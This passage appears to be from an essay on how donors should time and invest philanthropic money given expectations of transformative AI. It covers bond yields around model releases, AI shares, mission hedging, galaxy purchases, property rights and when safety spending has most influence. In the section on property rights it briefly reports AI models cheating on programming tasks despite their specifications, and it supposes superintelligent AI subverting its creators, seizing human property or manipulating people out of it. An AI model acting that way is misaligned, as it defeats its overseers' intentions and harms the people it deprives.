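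Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has published one model in which AI expectations raise interest rates and another in which they lower them. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), AI labour goes disproportionately to whoever is rich when it arrives, and competition for wealth beforehand raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents the second model, in which the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. In that model, AI shifts wealth towards owners of risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may gain little or lose wages.

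In the second model, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%, which is encouraging for donors who can tolerate large losses. If the economy works like that, low interest rates are not evidence against short timelines, and shares could earn a very high return even if they are correctly priced.

### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studies how interest rates change when news about AI arrives, using 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. For each date, Andrews and Farboodi added up the daily changes in US government bond yields over several weeks before and after the release, adjusting for releases that came close together. They included the weeks before because outside testers sometimes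 had early access. They then repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years to see how often chance alone would produce changes as large.

Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the decline lasted about six weeks. For ten-year bonds, a change as extreme as the one seen within 15 trading days on either side of the release occurred around random dates less than 1% of the time. Correcting for testing many bonds at once raises this figure to about 4%, and the corrected figure for a window twice as long is about 13%. There is therefore reasonably good evidence of a real effect in the shorter window but not in the longer one.

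Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the first group, with a corrected figure of 0.7% in the shorter window. Yields didn't rise around the second group. Nvidia, which makes the chips that several AI companies use, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies mostly showed no unusual share price movement around either group.

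This result is puzzling because, on the standard theory, news that AI is closer should raise yields. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi consider, it would mean that each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 or 2.93 points. It would be strange for expectations to fall this much during three years in which AI improved so quickly. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations, including that AI enriches wealthy households, which save more of their income and so increase the demand for bonds.

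Another explanation is that AI makes government debt safer. Lustig, Kung and Paron point out in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth raises American tax revenue much more than it raises government spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the government's debt and, if investors fully priced this in, lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. But the price of insurance against an American default mostly moved no more than usual around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

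Björkegren added open-weight models to the sample, for a total of 47 releases, and found that yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases, rose by about the same amount around open ones, and hardly changed overall. Whether AGI forecasts had moved earlier or later also made no clear difference, although Andrews and Farboodi's strongest result depends on that distinction. Investors may be reacting to who will profit from AI rather than to how soon it will arrive. Neither study shows whether a donor should expect a tenfold return, and the level of interest rates remains the better evidence of what investors believe.

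A donor who trusts the standard theory could bet directly on rising interest rates by short-selling an inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment in 30 years. If the 30-year real yield rose from 2.75% to 5%, the bond would lose nearly half its value and the donor would profit. The bet pays off as soon as other investors change their minds, and the donor doesn't have to guess which companies will win. But it loses money if yields fall in response to AI news, as they did around the closed releases, or if they drop towards zero, as in Maresca's second model.

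### Getting the money out in time

A share's price rises when investors come to expect profits, which can be years before the profits arrive. This helps a shareholder with a short timeline. But if investors are badly underrating AI, the gain is delayed until they stop. If a holding grows by half over four years and then 20-fold in the fifth, as AI transforms the economy, the total return is 30-fold. Grants made in the first four years, however, could draw on at most 1.5 times the original money. The rest of the gain would come when money may do much less good.

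Private shares are even harder to time. Employees and early investors can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale or lists on a stock exchange, and they often have to wait several months after a listing. Some donors expect Anthropic to list around December 2026 and its shareholders to be free to sell by about June 2027. If the median time to transformative AI is seven years and the hazard is constant, the chance that it arrives during those six months is about 5%. That risk is tolerable, but a donor who plans to make large grants in early 2027 couldn't fund them by selling these shares. The best-known specialist funds mainly accept very wealthy investors, and their fees could take up to half of a very large gain.

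Leverage, or borrowing to invest, multiplies the gains when prices rise steadily, but a temporary fall can wipe out the investor. David Tykocinski, who helps run the hedge fund Maverick Capital, told Fortune (2026) that there could be an "air pocket" between the building of AI infrastructure and the productivity gains from it. If AI shares fell by 55% during such a gap and then rose 20-fold, someone who had bought them without borrowing would end up with nine times their original money. Someone who had borrowed a dollar for every dollar of their own would have lost everything before the recovery.

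Even a donor who is right about the odds may have no reason to borrow. The shares in the earlier example, with an even chance of growing 4.5-fold or halving, are a far better bet than most investors ever get. Yet a donor whose η is 1 would do the most expected good by putting only 86% of the fund into them and keeping the rest in cash. For a small donor, whose grants don't get worse as the budget grows, doubling the stake with an interest-free loan would raise the average multiple from 2.5 to 4, but it would also leave an even chance of having nothing to give. Other donors who hold the same shares would be short of money at the same time, so the loss would come when a grant might do the most good.

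### Whether buying AI shares speeds up AI

Some donors don't want to hold AI shares because they think investing in AI companies speeds up a dangerous technology. The size of this effect depends mainly on who receives the money. Someone who buys Nvidia shares on the stock exchange pays another investor, not Nvidia. A higher share price makes it easier for a company to raise money and to pay staff in shares, but a single buyer hardly affects the price. Buying new shares gives the company money, although another investor would often have bought them instead.

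As a rough estimate, if each dollar spent on existing shares leads to five cents of extra spending on AI, a $10 million purchase adds $500,000. AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and Halperin mentions a single bond issue in which Meta raised about $27 billion. If $27 billion of extra spending brought transformative AI forward by a month, the donor's purchase would bring it forward by about 48 seconds. Putting the $10 million into new shares that nobody else wanted would bring it forward by about 16 minutes. For a foundation investing $10 billion, the effect would be about 13 hours with existing shares and 11 days with new shares that nobody else wanted.

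Whether 48 seconds matters depends on how the donor later spends the money. Philanthropists will give AI safety nonprofits about $1.6 billion in 2026, by one estimate. If adding 1% to that funding does as much good as adding 1% to a $27 billion AI budget does harm, the donor could offset the harm from buying $10 million of existing shares by giving about $30,000 to AI safety. Someone who thinks AI spending is ten times as harmful would have to give $300,000, which is still small compared with the returns that make the shares attractive.

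So the objection is weak for donors who buy shares in large listed companies. It is much stronger for those who fund a young AI company with few other backers, since their money may decide whether the company survives. Large holdings also create a conflict of interest, even if the purchase has no effect on AI progress. A foundation that has most of its money in AI shares will become poorer if it campaigns successfully for slower AI development, which may bias its trustees toward funding something else.

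## What a dollar is worth in each future

A donor could be right about AI shares and still do little good with the gains if they come when money is no longer much use. The basic rule accounts for this with two factors, the chance that money is still usable and the value of a usable dollar relative to now. With transformative AI, it is easier to combine the two and consider each possible future separately. The relative value of a dollar in a given future is the good it does there divided by the good it does today, and it is zero if nobody can use the money there.

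### What money could still buy

If AI kills everyone or permanently takes control from people, a donor's savings buy nothing, even if they were invested in AI shares that rose a long way first.

Suppose instead that AI goes well, machines do nearly all the work, and property rights survive. Most of what donors pay for today would be cheap or already done. People without capital would need support, because their labour would no longer earn a wage, but in such a rich economy a very small tax could provide it. Animals might still need donors, as Caleb Maresca argued in a reply to ScienceMon, because a future that goes well for humans won't necessarily go well for animals.

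Some people think money could matter even more in a rich world than it does now. Carol N, who wrote Manifund's reply to MacAskill, explains in a comment on it that MacAskill expects futures in which humanity survives to vary enormously in value. A donor who could help humanity reach one of the best might then do more good than one who prevents extinction. But Mowshowitz, quoted in the same comments, expects that if things are going well, funding will be abundant and the best chances to affect the outcome will have passed.

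AI could also create abundance without preserving today's distribution of wealth. A government might divide the gains equally, or whoever controls the AI systems might ignore outside shareholders. A donor who had saved for years would then have no more to give than one who had spent everything at the start. Equal division might be very good for most people, but it would leave saved money almost as useless as it would be after extinction.

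Saved money looks much more valuable in a slow transition, in which donors can buy AI labour and people still run the world's institutions. Forethought suggests paying AI researchers to work on biodefence, information security, methods for understanding AI systems, and neglected subjects such as population ethics. Donors might also buy good medical or financial advice for people who would otherwise lack access to the best AI systems. Thinking would become cheap relative to most other things, and MacAskill and Davidson expect "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster than large institutions. It is unclear whether donors could spend well at that speed.

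If transformative AI doesn't arrive for decades, a donor who saves can later buy much the same things as today. Some of the best projects will already have funding, though, and the donor's aims may have changed. At a drift rate of 2% a year, the original aims have an 85% chance of surviving for eight years. If a dollar that still serves those aims does 70% as much good as a dollar spent today, a saved dollar is worth about 0.6 times as much as one spent today, after accounting for drift.

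### Adding up the futures

Suppose a small donor plans to hold AI shares until transformative AI arrives or, if it doesn't, for eight years. These numbers are illustrative:

| Future | Probability | Growth factor | Relative value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover or extinction | 0.2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Abundance | 0.3 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| AI labour for sale | 0.2 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
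| No arrival for decades | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.99 |

The abundance row combines two equally likely cases. A dollar has a relative value of 0.04 if property rights survive and zero if they don't. The total is 0.99, so holding a dollar does almost as much good as spending it now.

Someone who worked with averages would reach a very different answer. The average growth factor is 9.45 and the average relative value is 0.246, and multiplying them gives 2.3, a strong case for holding. The difference comes from the covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high at the same time:

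**average of (growth × value) = average growth × average value + covariance**

Here the covariance between growth and the value of a dollar is about −1.3. Takeover and abundance account for about three-quarters of the average growth, but a dollar does little or no good in those futures. Treating growth and value as independent therefore makes the case for holding look more than twice as strong as it is.

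The result also depends heavily on the future in which AI labour is for sale, which has only a 20% chance but contributes 60% of the total. If a dollar there were worth 0.5 instead of 0.3, the total would rise to 1.39, and at 0.1 it would fall to 0.59. Doubling the growth factor in the abundant future adds only 0.12, so evidence that AI shares will do very well in that future hardly matters to this donor.

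It would matter a lot to someone with MacAskill's view of surviving futures. If a dollar did as much good in an abundant world with property rights as it does today, the total would be 3.87. A donor who instead doubled the probability of takeover to 0.4, and reduced the other probabilities proportionally, would get 0.74. These two donors could make opposite choices about whether to spend now or save, even if they agreed on every investment return.

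### Holding what pays when the problem is worst

The negative covariance in the table isn't inevitable. *Mission correlation, more than just hedging* starts from the fact that the good a donor does is the amount given multiplied by its impact per dollar. Investments that pay off when each dollar can do more therefore raise the expected total. *When to diversify* measures this benefit by the covariance between an investment's returns and the future cost-effectiveness of giving.

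Mission hedging applies this idea to investments in harmful industries. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran proposed it for foundations, and *A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'* (Hillebrandt, 2018) extended it to other causes, including AI risk. For example, a foundation that fights climate change might buy oil shares. If the world burns more oil than expected, the foundation has more money when it needs more.

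In Hillebrandt's example, a $1 million endowment earns $50,000 from ordinary investments whether the world warms by 1°C or 4°C. If invested in oil shares, it earns $10,000 in the milder case and $60,000 in the hotter one. Each $1,000 of grants buys 10 years of healthy life in the milder case and 100 in the hotter one. If the two cases are equally likely, oil shares earn $15,000 less on average, but the grants they fund buy an average of 3,050 healthy years, compared with 2,750 from ordinary investments.

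The oil shares' advantage depends on grants becoming much more effective as warming gets worse. If $1,000 bought fewer than 40 healthy years in the hotter case, ordinary investments would do more good. For example, if it bought only 10 in both cases, the oil shares would buy 350 healthy years and the ordinary investments 500. Hillebrandt recognised that grants might do more good as the problem grew, then less once it was too late to help.

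The main difficulty with holding AI shares as a hedge is that they may have risen most after an AI takeover, when a safety grant is worth nothing. Before a takeover, a grant may become more valuable as AI companies move faster. At least one early investor in Anthropic invests in AI and spends the proceeds on safety, partly because the money is needed more if AI progresses quickly. The same investor accepts that this works badly on very short timelines, since shares in private companies are hard to sell.

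Dickens tested the strategy in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, using data up to 2022. The model compares moving a little money into AI-related shares with moving it into a well-diversified portfolio that uses some borrowed money. Hedging usually did worse, mainly because share returns only loosely follow an industry's progress. Across 66 industries between 1973 and 2013, the correlation between revenue growth and share returns was 0.21, and it fell to 0.04 after Dickens removed the movements of the whole market. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with AI systems' scores on standard tests, barely higher than the S&P 500's 0.15.

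AI now has far more influence on the share prices of large technology companies, so a hedge bought today would probably follow AI progress more closely. The model's other weakness, which is harder to fix with new data, is that Dickens had to assume how AI progress changes the value of safety research, and admits having basically made up the possible relationships. The main version treats research as drawing ideas from an urn. Your draw matters more if AI will arrive soon, because others have less time to draw the same idea, but it matters less if faster progress makes success hopeless. In another version, where wealth grows until AI arrives, no reasonable inputs favoured hedging.

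*Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* raises a different concern, that donors who own AI shares will have the most money if AI goes smoothly and the least if it goes badly. This may not hold, because a takeover could follow years of rising profits, and a crash in AI shares could just mean that the technology had disappointed investors. It also depends on the company. Someone who thinks Anthropic is the most careful developer should expect its shares to do best when safety grants are least needed, and might get a better hedge from its rivals' shares.

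If the table's other numbers stay the same, the covariance is negative until a dollar in the AI-labour future does more than 12 times as much good as a dollar today. AI shares can still be a good choice for money the donor has already decided to hold. If they lost half their value when AI failed to arrive, the total would still be 0.81. An ordinary fund that doubled in every future where AI arrived, and grew 1.5-fold otherwise, would give only 0.40. In both cases the donor would do better to spend the money now.

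### Buying galaxies

Even in a world of abundance, altruists might still be able to spend money on galaxies. The AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner repeatedly told friends in San Francisco about wanting to buy galaxies, according to The Currency's *The connections that turned a precocious teen into the fallen Nostradamus*. The idea is that AI could make it possible to settle other galaxies, and that whoever is in charge might sell the rights to them. An altruist could buy some and fill them with good lives. For someone who thinks twice as many good lives are twice as valuable, more money would still be useful after every charity on Earth had all it could use.

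Dividing the world's wealth by the number of accessible galaxies gives a rough price per galaxy. The world's assets are worth about $500 trillion, and the accessible universe contains about 20 billion times as much ordinary matter as the Milky Way. If the accessible universe were worth as much as all existing assets, each Milky Way-sized galaxy would cost the equivalent of $25,000 invested in the stock market today. One 2026 estimate ranges from 1% of that price, or $250, to the full $25,000. In another estimate, a millionth of the accessible universe is worth about $20 million, or $1,000 per galaxy.

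The lower limit rests on the guess that if galaxies sold for less than about 1% of the world's wealth, a later government would declare the sale unfair and cancel it, or shoot down the buyers' probes. This is a problem for the whole idea, because buyers who pay less are also less likely to keep their galaxies.

These prices also assume that the investor's wealth grows as fast as the world's. If the investor's share of world wealth halves, each galaxy costs twice as much in today's money. A fund of AI shares might do much better than average for a few years, but the investor would have to keep the larger share of world wealth until the auction. Capital earns a return today because production needs it. If advanced AI systems could build their own factories from raw materials, the owners of existing factories would lose much of their bargaining power.

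Even at $1,000 a galaxy, buying galaxies may be a poor use of money. The person who made that estimate thinks the best grants available now do about 100 times as much good per dollar. On that view, $20 million of grants does as much good as controlling one ten-thousandth of the accessible universe. If the alternative is a universe worth nothing, the grants would only have to raise the chance of a good future by 0.01 percentage points to do that much good. If the grants are that good, saving to buy galaxies would do about 0.01 times as much good as giving today, and using that figure instead of the table's 0.12 for abundance lowers the total to 0.88.

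### Whether ownership would survive

Nobody currently has a clear right to sell a galaxy. Bennett's *Property Rights in a Vacuum* explains that the Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim resources in space but doesn't mention private companies. American law treats that omission as permission. Even a clear law would be hard to enforce over such distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) notes that if an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years. It proposes putting superintelligent surveillance on every probe.

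Simon Lermen argues in *On owning galaxies* that property rights probably wouldn't even survive the arrival of superintelligence on Earth. Owners keep their property because they, or a state acting for them, can defend it. The Aztecs lost their gold to the Spanish, who had better weapons. A superintelligent AI would have far more power than any court, and could also talk people into signing their property away. If there were many such AIs, they might respect one another's property but not humans'. Even an AI that cared about everyone would have no obvious reason to preserve the existing distribution of wealth.

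The writer Scott Alexander replied to Lermen that AI companies train their systems to follow a written specification, which requires them to serve users and obey the law, rather than to pursue the general good. If that training still works on superintelligent systems, today's governments and companies could survive the transition largely intact, and money could remain valuable. The people in charge would mostly be rich and have little wish to abolish wealth. A revolution would be as hard to organise as usual, and there would be less time to organise it.

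Alexander's scenario relies on the large assumption that the training will keep working. Commenters pointed out that current models cheat on programming tasks despite their specifications. One cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who thinks the hardest part of alignment is getting an AI to do anything at all without subverting its creator's intentions.

The people in charge would also have to respect the claims of outside shareholders. Someone with a few thousand dollars in AI shares has no say in how a company trains its models, and a small committee that controlled superintelligent AI wouldn't need investors' money. One commenter expected such a committee to push shareholders aside, since major technological changes often let a new elite replace the old one. Alexander replied that the committee would have to include so many existing political and business leaders that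 it could plausibly keep the financial system.

Guive Assadi proposes a different safeguard in *The case for AI property rights*. If AIs could own property, they would have a reason to protect the legal system, and they might hesitate to seize human property by force for fear that their own would be seized next. But AIs would probably invest better than people, so they could legally come to own nearly everything. A donor would still own their shares, but those shares would be a shrinking part of the economy.

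For most donors, this dispute matters less than its scale suggests. If property rights were certain to survive abundance, the total in the table would rise from 0.99 to 1.11, and if they were certain to fail, it would drop to 0.87. The dispute matters much more to a donor who thinks a dollar in an abundant future would be as useful as a dollar now, because the total would then be 6.87 if property rights were certain to survive and still 0.87 if they were certain to fail. Donors who plan to save for the far future therefore need good reasons to expect property rights to last.

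### Global health and the coming abundance

The argument for giving early to global health looks simple. ScienceMon argues that superintelligence will leave either nobody to help or nobody who badly needs help. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, made a related argument in July 2026, recorded in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* He said that if AI brings abundance within 10 or 20 years, fewer causes will need philanthropy afterwards, so the case for spending now is much stronger. Reich thinks donors who got rich from AI should act on their own forecasts. He suggests that anyone unsure where to give consider GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor people, instead of leaving the money in a donor-advised fund.

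The argument depends on abundance reaching the poorest people. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, pointed out in the same conversation that the people who would benefit from a malaria vaccine can't vote in American elections and have too little money to influence what drug companies develop. A richer world wouldn't automatically change that. Maresca's reply to ScienceMon describes a future in which AI replaces nearly all human labour and a person's wealth depends mostly on what they owned beforehand. Billions of people could then be out of work with no savings.

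Suppose AI shares grow 20-fold while the poorest people stay as poor as they are now, and a dollar still helps them as much as it does today. If that future has a 5% chance, then even if the shares do no good in any other future, holding them does as much expected good as giving now, since 20 × 0.05 = 1. It is hard to be confident that the chance is below 5%.

But other people would probably help. In a world that rich, a modest tax or a few generous billionaires could end extreme poverty, and the donor's money would make a difference only if nobody else ended it. If there is a one in five chance of that, the break-even probability rises from 5% to 25%. A donor with ordinary investments that grow only 1.5-fold would need a probability of 67% even if nobody else helped. So the case for giving early is strong for most donors to global health, though weaker for those who own a lot of AI shares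 and think governments will neglect the poor.

The two extremes also change what a gift made today achieves. If AI goes well, there is a strong reason to save lives now, because a child who survives malaria in 2027 may live to enjoy the abundance, and later money cannot help a child who has died. If AI kills everyone in seven years, the same child gains seven years of life instead of perhaps 60. A 20% chance of that outcome lowers the expected gain by about 18%, which makes life-saving grants somewhat less valuable but still far better than saving money that nobody survives to spend. Programmes that pay for schooling to raise adult wages lose more of their value, because AI could reduce those wages even if everyone survives.

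Donors who spend now have options besides the usual charities. Jackson Wagner, another commenter on ScienceMon's question, suggested grants that would help poor people benefit from AI, such as campaigns for faster clinical trials and for the quick distribution of new medicines in poor countries. He had once written that a funder who expected AI soon and reacted by rushing money into quick improvements in welfare "almost seems like parody", but he explained that he meant very large funders and called ordinary donations to effective health charities admirable.

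Conrad (2026) makes the same case to professional grantmakers in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*. Conrad funds alternatives to meat and thinks there is at least an even chance of transformative AI within six years. If AI speeds up research on meat grown from cells, regulation is more likely than science to hold the product back, so grants for regulatory work become more valuable. Conrad guesses that some neglected projects of this kind could be 10 to 100 times better than a grantmaker's usual standard if transformative AI comes soon.

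In health, the equivalent would be paying for whatever AI can't speed up. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) includes a proposal to develop new vaccines for diseases of the poor and distribute them as widely as possible. Even if AI could design a vaccine in an afternoon, someone would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to remote clinics. Donors can start building trial networks and supply chains now, and these would save lives even if transformative AI took another 30 years.

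## When money can still influence the outcome

A grant meant to change how AI turns out can work only while the outcome is still open and the donor has some idea of what would help, whereas a measles vaccine works equally well whoever is ahead in AI. Influence is how much a dollar changes the chance of a good outcome. If $1 million of safety research lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.999%, its influence is 0.001 percentage points per million dollars. The marginal value of the money is its influence multiplied by how much better the good outcome is than the bad one.

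Money spent too early can go to the wrong problem, and money spent after the main decisions may change nothing, so its influence peaks somewhere in between. Donors who agree about when AI will arrive can still disagree about which year the peak will come. As the earlier table of futures showed, even a fairly small disagreement about what money could do at the peak can change whether a donor should save for it.

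### Which work to do early

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave the standard account of this problem in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Existential risks are those that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Ord wrote about people's working time, but most of his reasoning also applies to money.

His main reason for delay is nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what would help. Someone might spend a decade on one approach to AI safety and then learn that a different risk mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

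Ord counters this with four reasons for acting early. Course setting means correcting a mistaken direction. If a movement is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, every year of delay adds more of the wrong people. Self-improvement, like a degree, is more useful at 20 than at 60 because there is more time to use it. Growth covers anything that brings in more resources, and Ord thought an early hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. Serial depth applies to work whose stages must happen in order, as a builder can't start the tenth floor before finishing the ninth. Ord was least sure how much serial depth matters, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

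Ord thought it plausible that research on particular risks, if done too early, has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that early work on growth or direction is worth ten times as much as the same work done later. He recommended concentrating on growth and direction for about a decade, then moving to research on particular risks.

When he was writing, a survey of experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, so there seemed to be at least 25 years left. The decade he set aside for growth is now over, and a short timeline also leaves less time for growth to compound. A movement that grows 20% a year, which is within Forethought's 10–25% range for effective altruism's past growth, becomes 237 times larger in 30 years but only 3.6 times larger in seven. Some spending on growth is still worthwhile, but it has to work quickly.

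Ord lists money among the resources least affected by nearsightedness, because its owner can later spend it on whatever turns out to matter. This flexibility is the greatest advantage of holding money. But money in an index fund doesn't train anyone, correct anyone's course, or complete the first stage of a long project. One reader pointed out in 2014 that doing research also teaches people things that planning would not, so a donor who waits for a clearer view may be putting off the work that would provide it.

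### Preparing for an early arrival

Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute replied to Ord in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that if AI comes early, less work will have gone into making it safe, so each extra piece of work helps more. People in the 2040s can prepare for AI that arrives in 2050, but only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives in 2028.

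His model starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. If AI safety might need $10 million of research or $10 billion, each doubling of the total adds about the same chance of success. An extra $1 million therefore does about 100 times as much good when the total is $10 million as when it is $1 billion. Comparing a unit of work aimed at AI that comes soon (S) with one aimed at AI that comes later (L) gives:

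**value(S) / value(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)**

Here p is the probability of that scenario, n is how relevant today's work would be in it, and r is the total work that people will have done on the problem by the time they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt defined "soon" as within 20 years and "later" as the 50 years after that, and asked colleagues for estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying them gives 3.3, so by these estimates work aimed at an early arrival was worth about three times as much as work aimed at a later one, even though an early arrival seemed much less likely.

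A second model assumes that extra work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase when AI arrives. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem, and the median estimate was three times as much for the later one. The ratio falls to 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours the later scenario. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. He concluded that the two kinds of work were of similar value and that people were probably neglecting the early scenarios. But the estimates varied a lot, and replacing the median of 10 with the lowest answer, 1.4, reduces the first model's result from 3.3 to 0.46.

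For a donor with a seven-year median, the original comparison is no longer close, since a constant hazard implies an 86% chance that AI arrives within 20 years. The same reasoning applies to shorter periods, with a 26% chance that AI arrives within three years and a 37% chance that it arrives in the seven years after that. If the later problem will receive five times as much work in total, a dollar aimed at the next three years does about 3.5 times as much good as one aimed at the later period, leaving aside any difference in relevance. A fund that stays invested until 2030 can't pay for any of the work aimed at those three years.

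Cotton-Barratt also noticed a social pressure against preparing for early arrival. If the chance is small, the preparation will probably look like a waste of time afterwards, and people dislike looking foolish. Trustees who spend half an endowment by 2029 and then see nothing dramatic happen will probably look foolish too, even if they made the right decision.

Forethought's January 2026 note on short timelines adds another factor, the value of the future that safety work protects. MacAskill and Taylor think that if AI research is fully automated by 2027, society will have little time to deal with its other problems, such as the risk of a small group seizing power. By Taylor's estimates, a future without an AI takeover would be 29% more valuable if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, and by MacAskill's, 54% more valuable. To justify concentrating on 2027, someone would therefore need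 to expect to reduce takeover risk by 29% or 54% more than they could for 2035.

MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. They are less convinced that funders do, because few projects could make good use of tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027. They recommend that funders trying to prevent a takeover concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035, and that those trying to improve the future in other ways look even later, perhaps to 2045.

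The note also gives a reason to spend sooner. Many people in AI safety work at the leading AI companies or collaborate with them, so their ideas have a good chance of reaching the people in charge. That access will shrink if a government takes over AI development or the lead passes to China. A grant for a new safety method might have more influence now than a much larger one in 2035, because today's developers would use the results.

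### MacAskill's change of mind

MacAskill once doubted that people alive today have unusual influence. In a 2019 essay on whether we live at the most influential time in history, he compared periods by asking when someone who cares about the long-term future would most want extra resources for direct work. If civilisation lasts a million years, only one of its 10,000 centuries can be the most influential, so he thought it would take very strong evidence to show that it is ours. He also argued that people keep learning more about what matters, so later generations would probably use the money better. Critics answered that early centuries are more likely to be the most influential, because extinction or a permanent dictatorship would leave nothing for anyone to influence later.

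In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he had "really changed" his view on AI timelines. He took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, and took the possibility of an intelligence explosion even more seriously. This puts a very influential period in the near future rather than the present. Much as in 2019, his case for saving is that money grows while people learn how to use it, but the wait is now a few years instead of centuries. A donor who misjudges the timing of peak influence by two years could miss it altogether.

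### Whether AGI is a deadline

In the July 2026 conversation, MacAskill and Davidson argue that donors should spend most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion. According to Forethought's summary, the first step in their case is to stop treating AGI's arrival as a deadline for spending everything. If AI that can do nearly all cognitive work arrives in 2030, governments, courts and factories will still exist the next day, and many of the most important decisions will still be ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls these "grand challenges", which include new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, a race to claim resources in space, and the treatment of digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. A donor who still had money could try to influence each of them.

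Mowshowitz thinks there will be no useful period of this kind. He expects that by the time donors spend their savings, everyone will be dead, people will have lost control of events, or things will be going well and funding will be plentiful. He therefore thinks donors who expect an explosion soon should spend as quickly as they can to make it go well. In all three cases the outcome is already settled, whereas MacAskill and Davidson want to spend before that. So the disagreement is largely about how long the outcome stays open once AI can do most of the work.

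Forethought's January note suggests that this period could be short if AI comes early. It associates automation by 2027 with a rapid increase in capabilities and only limited time to use AI workers that people can control before superintelligence arrives. With automation in 2045, that time could be much longer. Donors with the shortest timelines have the most reason to worry about spending before AGI, but they may also have the least time to spend money after it.

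A large fund does less good if it has to be spent in a short period. Spending $10 billion in three months instead of three years means spending it 12 times as fast. If grants get worse at the rate assumed in most of the earlier examples (η = 1.5), the last dollar does about 2.4% as much good as it would over three years. If η is 0.5, it does 29% as much. The case for holding therefore depends on whether donors can spend very quickly without running out of good projects. MacAskill and Davidson think AI labour will let them.

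### Hiring AI instead of people

A charity that wants to double its research staff has to find, interview and train people, then hope they stay. Many of the best candidates already have jobs, so more money often just raises salaries. Forethought points out that once an AI system can do a particular job, a donor can "employ" as many equally skilled copies as the budget allows, without having to search for them.

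The donor would pay for computing time and have the AI systems work on a problem. If a year of good research costs $200,000 from a person and $10,000 from an AI system, $10 million buys 50 years of human work or 1,000 years of AI work. These prices are invented, but they show how a donor could buy more research by waiting, even if the money didn't grow.

Other buyers could reduce that advantage. During an intelligence explosion, AI companies would want the same chips for their own research, which would be most valuable to them then. If they bid the price of AI labour up 20-fold, $10 million would again buy the donor 50 years of work. A donor could try to reserve computing time in advance, but a company that needed it badly might break the contract and pay compensation.

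Manifund objects that more labour doesn't remove the other reasons organisations grow slowly. They have to find out what to do and whether anyone wants it. Their staff have to learn to trust one another, and outsiders have to start taking them seriously. Manifund also doubts that people can quickly go from giving away small amounts to huge ones and do it well, citing MacKenzie Scott, who has given away billions of dollars of Amazon wealth.

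Suppose a project takes 100 weeks of thinking and 50 weeks of waiting for experiments, votes or other people's replies. AI that thinks 100 times as fast would cut the thinking to one week, but the project would still take 51 weeks. Any further speedup would save less than one more week. If the project can influence the outcome only during the first six months after such AI arrives, it will finish too late unless somebody starts it before then.

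This is Ord's point about serial depth, and MacAskill accepts that it might defeat his whole argument. The preparatory spending he favours would shorten the wait. In this example, completing 30 of the 50 weeks of waiting beforehand would leave 21 weeks, which fits into six months.

Physical preparations have especially long lead times. In a comment on Manifund's reply, David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, gives the examples of growing plants in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. He thinks the risks of nuclear war and pandemics rise a lot as AGI approaches, so these projects should be well advanced before then. If a pilot factory takes four years to build and the median time until AI arrives is seven years, AI has a 33% chance of arriving before the factory is ready. Waiting three years to start raises that chance to 50%.

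Donors still have reasons to use AI labour now. Manifund notes that AI can already do many tasks, though it can't fully replace people, and wants donors to expand its use for good purposes while people still have some control. Donors would also learn which tasks AI does well and how much its work needs checking. These lessons might go out of date quickly, but a donor who had never managed AI researchers would be badly prepared to hire 10,000 of them.

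### Bargains and elections

The bargains MacAskill and Davidson expect depend on large institutions being slow to adapt. They think the patent system, for example, would stop making sense. A patent rewards an inventor for expensive research with a monopoly that usually lasts 20 years. If AI makes the research cheap, that reward may be far larger than necessary, and if technology advances by a century in a decade, the monopoly will outlast many generations of products. A donor could pay AI researchers to design useful medicines and publish the designs before anyone patented them.

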